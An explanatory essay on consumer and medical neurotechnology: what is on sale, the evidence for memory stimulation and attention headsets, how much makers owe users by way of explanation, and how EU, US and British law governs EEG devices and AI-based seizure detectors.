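A patient at a memory clinic has an illness that may justify some risk, and a doctor who can question a model's output. Someone who buys a headset to concentrate better usually has neither, so the headset's maker could owe customers more explanation than a hospital's supplier does. It could also owe them less, because a headset that plays a tone at the wrong moment does so little harm. The answer may depend on the device, since enhancement devices range from earbuds to electrodes inside the brain.

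### What is on sale and whether it works

*Consumer neurotech* (Bernáez Timón, 2026) reports that consumer companies now make up 60% of neurotechnology firms and EEG is their most common technology. Products include earbuds, headphones and glasses that record EEG, and a device that monitors fatigue.

Some of these products offer neurofeedback, which gives people a live measure of their brain activity so that they can learn to change it. One of the most careful trials, reported by the Neurofeedback Collaborative Group in 2021, tested it as a treatment for 144 children aged 7 to 10 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Some trained to lower the ratio of slow to fast brain waves, while others received a sham version that looked the same. Both groups improved, but the real training did not do significantly better than the sham. Healthy adults might respond differently, but the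 result shows why a customer's feeling of improvement is weak evidence that a product works.

Other products send a weak current through electrodes on the scalp, a technique called transcranial direct current stimulation. SharpBrains (2018) summarises a survey of people who used it at home. Most people treating an illness thought it worked, while most seeking only enhancement or restoration thought it didn't. More than 40% of buyers had stopped using their device or never started, and ten people reported serious skin burns. The survey had no sham group, so it cannot show whether either opinion was right. The Hospitalist describes a randomised trial of more than 200 people in which home stimulation, added to other treatment for depression, did no better than a sham.

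### How a memory stimulator picks its moment

The most impressive results come from electrodes inside the brain. Surgeons sometimes implant these for a week or more to find where a patient's epileptic seizures begin, and some patients agree to take part in memory experiments during that time.

Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues published one such experiment in 2018, with 25 patients. Each patient first studied lists of words without stimulation and later tried to recall them. The researchers used the recordings to train a separate model for each patient, which learned how brain activity differed between words the patient later remembered and words the patient forgot. The model was a logistic regression:

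p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)),

where p is the predicted chance of recall, each x is the strength of one frequency at one electrode, each w is a learned weight, and b is a constant. In later sessions, the system calculated p as the patient studied each word. If p was below 0.5, it stimulated the brain for half a second.

If the weighted sum for a word is −0.4, p is about 0.40 and the system stimulates, but if the sum is 0.4, p is about 0.60 and the system does nothing.

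When the electrodes stimulated the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, patients recalled about 15% more words than on lists without stimulation. This is a relative gain, so someone who normally remembered four words would remember 4.6. Because the comparison was with no stimulation, the figure does not show how much the model's timing contributed. A comparison with stimulation at random moments would have tested that better.

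In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues used a model to choose the pattern of stimulation as well. In a small group of epilepsy patients, they recorded cells in two connected parts of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. Their model learned to predict the firing of CA1 cells from the firing of CA3 cells when patients memorised successfully. The researchers then stimulated CA1 in the predicted pattern while patients looked at images they had to remember. Short-term memory improved by 37%, and longer retention, tested later, improved by 35%.

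Later results are more mixed. In 2023 Michael Kahana and colleagues applied the first method to eight epilepsy patients who had also suffered a moderate or severe head injury, and recall rose by 19%. In 2024 Brent Roeder and colleagues, from Hampson's group, tried fixed stimulation patterns meant to help 14 patients remember particular kinds of image. Memory changed noticeably in about 22% of cases, sometimes for the worse. These changes were more common among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

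None of this shows that the method would help healthy people, who have less room to improve. They would also have to risk bleeding and infection from brain surgery done solely for the experiment, whereas the epilepsy patients already had electrodes for medical reasons.

The first model also shows how little a readable formula can explain. With 100 electrodes and eight frequencies, it would have 800 weights. Anyone could look them up, but a large weight might only help to cancel noise, as in Haufe and colleagues' example of the heartbeat. A patient would learn more from being told that the system stimulates when recall looks unlikely, how often that prediction is correct, and how often memory gets worse.

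### Why a healthy user might be owed more

A patient with severe Parkinson's disease may reasonably accept a small risk to be able to walk. A healthy student who wants to revise for longer has much less to gain, so the same risk is harder to justify. The European Commission has used similar reasoning. According to the European Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission*, the Commission's representatives said that products with no medical purpose should present little or no risk, and that every possible risk needs careful thought when no health professional supervises their use. This is a strong argument for safety testing, but explaining the model would not protect the student from skin burns caused by the device.

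The lack of a clinician matters more for explanation. Durán and Jongsma's defence of opaque models relied partly on a doctor being involved, but a headset owner doesn't have one. The maker would have to explain some of what a doctor would have, such as whom the device suits and when to ignore it.

Makers can also define their own target. A company that sells a seizure detector can be proved wrong, because neurologists have a definition of a seizure, even if they often disagree about recordings. There is no comparable definition of a "focus score". One formula that researchers have used since the 1990s is

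score = beta / (alpha + theta),

where the three terms are the strengths of fast, medium and slow brain rhythms. Suppose a wearer's readings are 6, 8 and 12, which gives a score of 0.30. The wearer then clenches their jaw, and electrical activity from the muscles adds 4 to the beta reading. The score rises to 0.50, although the wearer is no more attentive than before. The formula is completely interpretable, and the maker could print it on the box. The buyer would still need to know whether the score follows attention or jaw muscles, which only a test can establish.

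Neurofeedback makes this problem worse because it trains the wearer to raise the score. After a month, the score might be higher only because the wearer has learned to tense the right muscles. A maker that cites customers' rising scores as evidence of success is judging its product by a measure it designed itself.

A device might also alter the judgement its owner uses to assess it. If stimulation made people more confident but no more accurate, they would probably rate it highly. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, raises a broader version of this concern in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* (September 2026). It warns that systems combining AI with neurotechnology could infer people's mental states, tailor their influence to each person and shape thinking through continuous feedback, though it acknowledges that many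 of these capabilities are unevenly developed.

The worry that today's products alter users' judgement is mostly speculative. The home users who found stimulation useless for enhancement could evidently still criticise it. But the possibility is a good reason to measure performance with an outside test instead of asking users how sharp they feel.

### Why a healthy user might need less

Adults may drink coffee, learn chess or pay for a memory course without proving that any of these will help, and nobody requires the seller to explain the neuroscience. Arguably, the same freedom should apply to concentration headsets. If a headset doesn't work, the owner has lost some money and can stop using it, as many buyers of stimulators apparently did. Requiring companies to explain every model could keep small ones out of the market and produce documents that few customers would read.

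Dafna Feinholz, UNESCO's head of bioethics, wants accountability for neurotechnology even when its users do not understand it. In UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025), she compares them to restaurant diners, who need not know how to cook but can complain to the owner if a spaghetti carbonara makes them sick.

The comparison supports transparency and compensation more than explanation. It works well for a headset that overheats but less well for one that measures the wrong thing. A diner notices food poisoning, but a wearer may never discover that the headset's attention score is meaningless, so complaints cannot replace published tests.

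The argument that small effects justify light rules also applies mainly to devices that only record. Stimulators put energy into the brain, and scientists disagree about how risky that is outside a clinic. Devices worn on the head have the advantage over implants of being easy to remove, but removal ends the exposure and not necessarily the effect. It is also inconsistent for sellers to promise a large improvement in thinking and then ask for light rules because the effects are small.

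Children have even less freedom to choose. *Regulating consumer use of transcranial direct current stimulation devices* notes that children have thinner skulls and developing brains, so stimulation could affect them much more. It cites evidence that some home users, including children who play games online, use higher currents for long periods. An adult may also have little real choice if an employer expects staff to wear a headset.

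### What the maker of an attention headset should disclose

The two standards would require different things of the company that makes the hypothetical concentration headset.

| Buyer's question | Lighter standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| What does the score measure? | A plain statement that it estimates attention from brain signals and is not a diagnosis | The signals behind it, the way the model combines them, and anything else that moves it, such as blinking or a clenched jaw |
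| How did the maker validate it? | Whether the maker tested it, and a summary of the result | Results against an independent attention task, by age group, and a comparison with tones at random times |
| When does it act? | "A tone plays when your score drops" | The threshold, whether it changes as the model adapts to the wearer, and a log of every tone |
| How can the wearer stop it? | An off switch, or taking it off | The same, plus a way to reset the model and a statement of any known after-effects |

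The second row matters most. Suppose a wearer's mind wanders during 10 minutes of a 100-minute session. The headset plays a tone in 7 of those minutes, but also in 18 (20%) of the other 90, so only 7 of the 25 tones, or 28%, are correct. The maker could truthfully advertise that the headset "detects 70% of lapses" without telling buyers that most tones interrupt good work. Knowing both the detection rate and the false alarm rate would be more useful to a buyer than a feature attribution for every tone.

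The maker should also test the product it sells. A laboratory study with 64 electrodes is weak evidence for a headband with two, and a trial of one stimulator is weak evidence for another that uses a different current or position. If a product uses an attention score to time its tones, a fair trial would play them at random times for half of the volunteers and compare the two groups on a task that did not use EEG. If both groups improved equally, the attention score would have added nothing.

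For this headset, the lighter standard seems adequate in every row except validation. A wearer can ignore a tone, and the stricter answer on how the model combines signals would mainly help independent researchers, whom the maker could give access directly. If the headset instead delivers a current, the wearer should know exactly what triggers the current, its maximum strength, how long it can last and how to stop it at once. The device would still need fixed limits. The standard should therefore depend on what the device does to the user and who is there to catch an error. Healthy users almost always need better evidence than the market now provides, though they do not always need more explanation than patients do.

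### European rules for devices with no medical purpose

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers some products that have no medical purpose if they are listed in its Annex XVI. According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2023), a product must also fall within the scope of the EU's common specifications before it is assigned a risk class. The list includes equipment that sends electrical currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity. A headset that only records EEG and plays a tone sends no such currents or fields, so it falls outside these rules if it has no medical purpose.

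By default, non-medical stimulators would have been in class I, the lowest risk class. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2347* (2022) moved them to class III, the highest. It lists possible side effects from headaches and skin irritation to seizures and atypical brain development, and states that unintended changes to the brain may be difficult to reverse. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must now confirm that the product performs as intended and that its maker has reduced the risks as far as possible. Requiring evidence of performance and safety is closer to London's position than to Rudin's.

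The scientific basis for the change was thin. A company that makes stimulators complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman found that the Commission had relied only on sources, mostly from 2013 and 2014, supplied by the member states that requested the change, and had not checked whether newer research disagreed. The Commission replied that it is not a scientific body and had consulted national experts. It had also invited comments for four weeks in the summer and received 21, four of them about brain stimulation. All four were highly critical, and three objected that equipment without a medical purpose would be in a higher class than the same equipment with one.

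That difference makes some sense, since a doctor usually supervises the medical version. But the company argued that the regulation presents the dangers as inherent in the technology, and that ethics boards had begun to cite those dangers as reasons against medical research. Antal (2025), in *Note of concern regarding the sources of scientific evidence*, also objects to the evidence behind the change. The Ombudsman did not rule on whether class III was correct.

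The European Ombudsman's *Commission agrees to Ombudsman proposal to verify evidence* (2024) reports that the Commission agreed to recheck the evidence. The Commission's scientific committee then drafted an opinion, summarised in the European Office of Cyprus' *Public consultation*. In the draft, the committee finds strong evidence that stimulation is safe under professional supervision and current safety guidelines, but limited information about non-medical use, and it raises concerns about unsupervised use. Both sides can cite these findings. The Commission took comments until 2 February 2026, and no final opinion appears to have followed by early December. The stimulators appear to remain in class III for now.

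The European Commission excludes electrodes inside the body from the non-medical stimulation group. The rule that puts a headband in the highest class therefore would not cover an implant to improve a healthy person's memory, even though the implant would be far riskier. Nobody sells such an implant, and other laws could apply, but the gap would matter if the memory experiments led to a product.

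### The American boundary between wellness and medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach in its guidance *General Wellness* (2026), reissued that January. The agency does not intend to examine whether a product is a medical device, or whether it meets the rules for one, if the product is intended only for general wellness and presents a low risk. Claims to improve concentration, multitasking or learning capacity count as wellness claims.

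The headset would therefore probably qualify, though the FDA also recommends checking whether the agency actively regulates products of the same type. In the app, the maker could suggest that a wearer with unusual readings might find it helpful to see a health professional. But the headset would fall outside the policy if the maker named ADHD, called the readings abnormal or advertised the headset as "medical grade".

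Stimulators and implants would not qualify, even with the same modest claims. The FDA gives a neurostimulation product that claims to improve memory as an example of a product that is not low risk, because of the dangers of electrical stimulation.

The policy is weakest on validation. A wristband that displays blood pressure needs evidence that its figures reflect real blood pressure, because doctors use that measurement. An invented attention score does not imitate any clinical value, so it would probably not need such evidence. Its maker therefore faces less scrutiny for a number that nobody else can check. The FDA states that a product's inclusion under the policy does not establish that it is safe or effective, but shoppers are unlikely to know that.

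| Product | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| EEG headset that plays a tone to aid concentration | Outside the medical device rules | Probably a general wellness product |
| The same headset, designed and sold to diagnose ADHD | Medical device | Outside the wellness policy |
| Headband that sends current through the skull to improve memory | Class III, although it has no medical purpose | Outside the wellness policy |
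| Implant to improve a healthy person's memory | Outside the non-medical stimulation group | Outside the wellness policy |

Marketing claims alone carry less weight in Europe. Mondaq's *CJEU Ruling Clarifies Scope Of Medical Device Definition* describes a case about blank wristbands for identifying hospital patients. The seller had advertised that they could improve patient safety, but the EU's highest court held that a medical device must also objectively perform a medical purpose, and that identifying a patient is not one. By the same reasoning, a vague mention of brain health in an advertisement might not make an attention headset a medical device. A headset that actually assessed people for ADHD would be much harder to present as a wellness product.

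### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's 194 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers both consumer and medical products, so it applies to the attention headset whether the headset is classed as a wellness product or a medical device. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes that the Recommendation is not legally binding but could influence future laws or the enforcement of existing ones.

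The recommendation calls on states to prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use enhancement. It also asks them to decide which uses are acceptable, which are off limits and which need strict conditions. This leaves the hardest decisions to national governments, but a single rule for all enhancement would make little sense.

A guide by the Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO recommends that consumer devices have simple opt-out features. Workers should use neurotechnology only if they actively agree, and should be able to withdraw at any time. Healthy children should not use it to improve their performance, although uses with scientific support, such as helping students with learning difficulties, may be acceptable. Under this guidance, a school could not give concentration headsets to a whole class before an exam, even if every parent had read a full explanation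 of the algorithm.

The recommendation also includes a transparency principle, which Inside Privacy summarises as openness by everyone involved about their activities. A headset maker could probably satisfy this by describing its activities in general terms, without publishing an error rate. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) also calls for clear guidelines on devices sold directly to consumers. The council now plans a voluntary seal for responsible companies, and the International Brain Initiative's *EBC introduces the Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies* describes a pilot to refine the criteria. The seal would help buyers most if companies had to publish independent tests of their devices' scores to earn it.

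## What the law now requires

A company that sells hospitals a neural network for intensive care, which reads a ten-electrode EEG and sounds an alarm when it detects status epilepticus, faces far more law than the maker of a concentration headset because its product has a medical purpose. Most of the main rules in the EU, the United States and Britain require information about the system, but none requires the network to be interpretable. A few may also entitle someone to an explanation of a single output, depending on how courts interpret them and how much of the decision a person makes.

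| Rule | Explanation of a single output | Information about the system |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 (information) | Disputed | Yes, from August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (oversight) | Disputed | Yes, from August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (accuracy and security) | No | Yes, from August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 (right to explanation) | Yes, but seldom for medical devices | Only the AI's role in the decision |
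| EU data protection law | Yes, for fully automated decisions | Yes, in the same cases |
| US device review | No | Yes |
| US test for decision-support software | Yes, if the maker wants to avoid device review | Yes, in the same cases |
| US health-records rule | No | Yes, unless the government has repealed it |

### How a device becomes high-risk in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

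- The AI is itself a product covered by one of the EU safety laws that the Act lists, or it is a safety component of such a product.
- That law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The list includes the Medical Device Regulation. According to non-binding MDCG guidance (2025), AI devices in class IIa, IIb or III meet both conditions, while most in class I do not. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or above, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed seizure can cause such harm, so the company should expect one of the higher classes.

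A hospital that builds the same network for its own patients could avoid the high-risk rules, because the MDCG lists in-house devices as outside their scope. The device regulation sets its own conditions for in-house devices, but patients might still have less protection with an opaque in-house network than with an opaque commercial one.

Today's adaptive stimulators may fall outside the AI Act. Elizalde Carranza explains in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* that the Act does not cover systems that only carry out rules defined by humans. A stimulator with two thresholds seems to fit that description, but a learned controller would not, so the Act would start to apply at about the point where a stimulator became hard to interpret. The seizure score 2HELPS2B is less clear, since a doctor can add it up by hand but an algorithm chose the point values.

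A company that builds its alarm into a larger EEG monitor probably can't avoid the rules by presenting the alarm as a way to save staff time. A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to reduce risks to health or if its failure would endanger someone. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count false negatives, false positives and late outputs as possible failures, provided the danger is more than theoretical.

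### Dates after the 2026 amendments

In the European Union, the duties for high-risk AI in medical devices now begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, made the change, citing delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the bodies that will assess products. The law firm Cooley also lists medical devices under the 2028 date.

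Devices lawfully on sale before the deadline are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. If the company sells its first unit in July 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model after the deadline, and a hospital could buy a new unit in 2032 that does not have to meet the duties. The exemption also gives the company a reason to postpone a major update, even one that would help the device detect more seizures. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and this could include systems for publicly owned hospitals, depending on whether those hospitals count as public authorities.

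The Commission may also reduce these duties before they apply. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where makers can skip parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because product law already gives equal or better protection. It must not lower the overall level of protection. The requirement to provide instructions for use is an obvious candidate, since device law already includes it.

A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further by moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). Most of the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to Section B products. The July 2026 regulation made this move for machinery but left medical devices in Section A. If the EU moves devices too, Articles 13 to 15 will no longer bind the company directly.

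### What the maker must tell the hospital

Article 13 concerns the "deployer", which here means the hospital. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the hospital to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must include:

- the system's purpose, and any known or foreseeable use that could endanger patients
- its tested accuracy, and anything likely to change it
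- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients and relevant facts about the training and test data
- where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain an output
- the measures for human oversight, the maintenance it needs and, where relevant, how to read its logs

A user can interpret an AI system's output without understanding the model that produced it. A nurse who hears an alarm, for example, needs to know what it means, how often it is right and what to check next. The company that makes the system could supply all of this without explaining how the network works.

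The choice of accuracy figures matters more. In Alsherbini and colleagues' test of Ceribell's Clarity, the sensitivity was 87.5% and the specificity about 94%, but only 16% of alarms were right. Article 13 requires accuracy figures without naming this one. It also depends on how common the condition is:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

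In that test, about 1.3% of the recordings showed status epilepticus. On a ward where 10% of recordings showed it, about 62% of alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. The instructions should therefore state the prevalence in the test, because without it a hospital could badly misjudge how many false alarms to expect.

The Medical Device Regulation already requires much of this information. *Aligning XAI with EU Regulations for Smart Biomedical Devices* (Sovrano, Lognoul and Vilone) lists what a device's instructions must contain, including its purpose, target patients, performance, remaining risks and side effects. The instructions must be easy to read and understand, and those for patients should use simpler language than those for clinicians. The MDCG says that device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, a gap the AI Act is meant to fill.

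### Whether anyone can oversee the alarm

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. These overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its outputs correctly, override them and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine.

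The article mentions "interpretation tools" only as an example of something to take into account. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, so a heatmap on every alarm might be weaker evidence of compliance than it looks. Stronger evidence would come from giving nurses and doctors a mix of right and wrong alarms and measuring how many wrong ones they reject.

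*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that persist after a maker has met the Act's other requirements. A maker therefore cannot use human oversight to justify selling an inaccurate detector. The maker also cannot provide all of the oversight itself. If nobody on the night shift can read an EEG, a better screen will help only a little. The article allows the maker to specify measures for the hospital to carry out. The most useful measure in this case would be an on-call specialist who can view the trace remotely.

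An implant with a learned controller would act too fast for anyone to approve each adjustment. The Act requires oversight that suits the system's risks and autonomy, which here could mean preset limits, a log and a stop function. Stopping abruptly might bring back severe symptoms, so it would not be safe for every patient.

### Accuracy and security in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It also requires makers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs become training data for later decisions. If a hospital retrained the seizure detector on its own labels, the detector could assign higher confidence to its mistakes.

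Where appropriate, makers must take security measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and altered inputs, which are attacks that worry critics of opaque AI. A company that adapts a public EEG model therefore has good reason to check where the model came from and to test the detector on altered recordings like those Cong and colleagues prepared using public models.

None of this requires an explanation. "Appropriate" is vague, and Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions that they hope technical standards will help fix. Until such standards exist, a maker can't be sure how much testing is enough. Device law already requires some protection against unauthorised access, so the company can't leave security until 2028.

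### What a patient can demand

Article 86 is the AI Act's clearest right to an explanation, but it will rarely help neurology patients. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies to decisions that a deployer bases on a system listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. Medical devices normally become high-risk through Annex I instead, which lists product laws. If a memory clinic's AI wrongly labelled a patient with Lewy body dementia, the patient would therefore usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86, even if the mistake changed their treatment.

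A device can fall under both annexes. Annex III includes systems for emergency triage, so EEG software that decided which emergency patients a doctor saw first might qualify. The hospital would then have to give a patient "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The hospital might say that the software ranked the patient as low priority and that a doctor accepted the ranking after a brief examination, without describing the network's calculation.

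*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer federation BEUC, argues that these explanations must also enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. The triage patient would then need to know what information had lowered their priority, so that they could point out an error in it.

Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. AlgoSoc takes that other law to be mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a machine alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, the GDPR entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Sovrano and colleagues cite guidance from Europe's data protection authorities that this means the reasons or criteria behind the decision, not complex details of the algorithm.

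The EU's highest court strengthened this right in a credit case in February 2025. It held that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. It suggested that a company could show how different data would have changed the result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation.

The right does not apply if a neurologist reads the trace and makes the decision. It is less clear whether it applies on a ward where nobody can read the trace. In 2023 the same court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, an alarm might also be an automated decision if staff always follow it because they cannot check it. A court could decide that emergency medicine is different, but a hospital should not assume that the right does not apply just because a nurse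 is present.

Sovrano and colleagues think that, among brain devices, this right applies mainly to closed-loop implants. One of their examples is a responsive neurostimulator, which detects abnormal activity in people with epilepsy and stimulates the brain to stop it. It is debatable whether each pulse is a "decision" with a significant effect on the patient. Explaining the device's general rule and providing a log of when it acted would be more useful than explaining every pulse separately.

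### Do Articles 13 and 14 require explanation?

Some lawyers think Article 13 clearly requires explainability, because a hospital can't interpret an output without knowing something about how the system reached it. The MDCG's guidance gives them some support. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that, in the MDCG's view, device law and the AI Act together help ensure that makers design, document and deploy AI devices in a transparent and explainable way.

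The wording of the Act favours a narrower reading. Makers must describe a system's ability to help explain its outputs only "where applicable", and the maker of a system without that ability arguably has nothing to describe. Article 86 also shows that the legislators could explicitly demand explanations when they wanted to. Sovrano and colleagues accept that no law explicitly requires explanation methods, though they consider these methods crucial for compliance. The company could probably satisfy Article 13 with a black box if it gave the hospital enough information to know what an alarm meant and when to doubt it. An alarm without that information would probably fail on either reading.

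If explanation methods are optional, makers still have to decide when one would help. Sovrano and colleagues propose a way to choose:

1. A legal expert lists each duty to inform or explain and identifies its purpose, such as helping a hospital interpret an output or helping a person contest a decision.
2. AI experts sort explanation methods by the question each one answers, such as "what happens if this input changes?"
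3. The team matches each duty with the methods whose questions serve its purpose.

The seizure detector could be matched in a similar way.

| Purpose of the duty | Question to answer | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Help staff interpret an alarm | How likely is this alarm to be right? | A confidence figure that the maker has checked against actual errors |
| Help staff notice a malfunction | Is the network reacting to a loose electrode? | The raw trace, with a score for each channel |
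| Help a patient contest an automated decision | What would have changed the result? | A counterfactual explanation |
| Tell the hospital how accurate the system is | How often is it wrong, and for which patients? | Test results, with no explanation method |

The engineering guide *Transparency and Provision of Information* also links explanation techniques to individual paragraphs of Article 13. But a technique that suits a legal duty can still misdescribe the model, as Grad-CAM did in Siegel and colleagues' tests on brain scans. Article 13 requires the instructions to be "correct". A company that said an unfaithful heatmap showed what the network had used would arguably break that rule, though a company that offered no heatmap would not. Companies therefore have a legal reason to test their explanations before advertising them.

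### The American rules

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from the rules on medical devices. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or recording equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software.

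Because the seizure detector analyses an EEG signal, it fails the first condition however well its output is explained. A calculator for 2HELPS2B has a much better chance, since a clinician identifies the patterns and the software only adds up the points.

The fourth condition comes closest to rewarding interpretable models. If a dementia tool added up curves for age and memory scores, a doctor could see exactly how it reached its recommendation, which would be hard to do with a neural network using the same inputs. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. But reviewable tools get less scrutiny from the FDA, so a maker might offer a persuasive explanation in place of a clinical test, which London would consider a mistake.

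For software that counts as a device, the FDA mainly looks for evidence of safety and effectiveness. In 2024 the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for machine-learning devices. These nonbinding principles encourage makers to communicate a device's purpose, development and performance and, when available, its logic. The words "when available" leave room for devices whose logic can't be explained.

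The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is more detailed. It recommends that makers describe the model and its data, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and plan how to monitor the device after sale. It also discusses data poisoning and altered inputs. Even final FDA guidance only makes recommendations, but a company should check for a later version before submitting a device for review.

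The main cybersecurity duties are binding. A maker of a device that contains software and can connect to the internet must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, show that it has processes to keep the device secure, and supply a list of the device's software components. That list might name every code library without revealing that the company had adapted a public EEG model. The EU's Article 15, by contrast, expressly mentions poisoned pre-trained components.

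From January 2025, another federal rule required developers of certified electronic health record systems to give users access to up to 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, including its purpose, inputs, training data, validation and known limits. The rule did not require them to explain individual predictions. It applied to the developer of the record system, so it would not normally have covered a company selling a separate EEG monitor. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these disclosures, so a hospital should check whether they still apply before relying on them.

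### Changes in Britain

Great Britain has its own device regulations and no general AI law like the EU's. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required device makers to monitor their products after sale and report most serious incidents within 15 days. These rules could help reveal a detector that misses seizures, but only if somebody recognises the misses.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also relaxed the general restriction on automated decisions but kept a tighter one for decisions based on sensitive data, including health data. When a significant decision is made without meaningful human involvement, people must receive information about it and be able to contest it and obtain human intervention. As in the EU, a hospital that routinely followed an alarm nobody could check would have trouble showing that human involvement was meaningful.

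### What the maker of the EEG reader must show

| | EU | US | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Clinical evidence for an outside assessor; from August 2028, accuracy and robustness under the AI Act | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, often through comparison with a device already on sale | Clinical evidence under British device rules |
| Instructions | Purpose, patients, performance and risks; from August 2028, the further details in Article 13 | Purpose, directions, warnings and other facts needed for safe use | Purpose, directions, warnings and other facts needed for safe use |
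| Human oversight | From August 2028, a design that lets staff interpret, override and stop the system | No equivalent general duty, though the FDA may ask for tests with users | No equivalent general duty |
| Security | Protection against unauthorised access; from August 2028, measures against poisoning and altered inputs where appropriate | A vulnerability plan, secure processes and a list of software components | Safe and reliable software, with no duty specific to AI |
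| After sale | Monitoring and incident reports | Incident reports and security updates | Monitoring and incident reports |
| Explanation of one alarm | Disputed under Articles 13 and 14; possible under the GDPR if no person meaningfully decides | Not required | Information about the decision, if no person meaningfully decides |

The 2028 entries assume that the company first sells the product or changes its design after the deadline, and that the EU does not remove medical devices from the Act's direct requirements before then.

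A hospital can ask for more in its purchase contract. For this device, it could require the share of alarms that were correct where the condition was about as common as among its own patients, the name of any public model the network was built from, and advance notice of updates. If the screen shows heatmaps, the hospital could also ask for them to be tested on cases where the correct location was known. The company could meet these requests without publishing its network, and the hospital would not have to wait until 2028.
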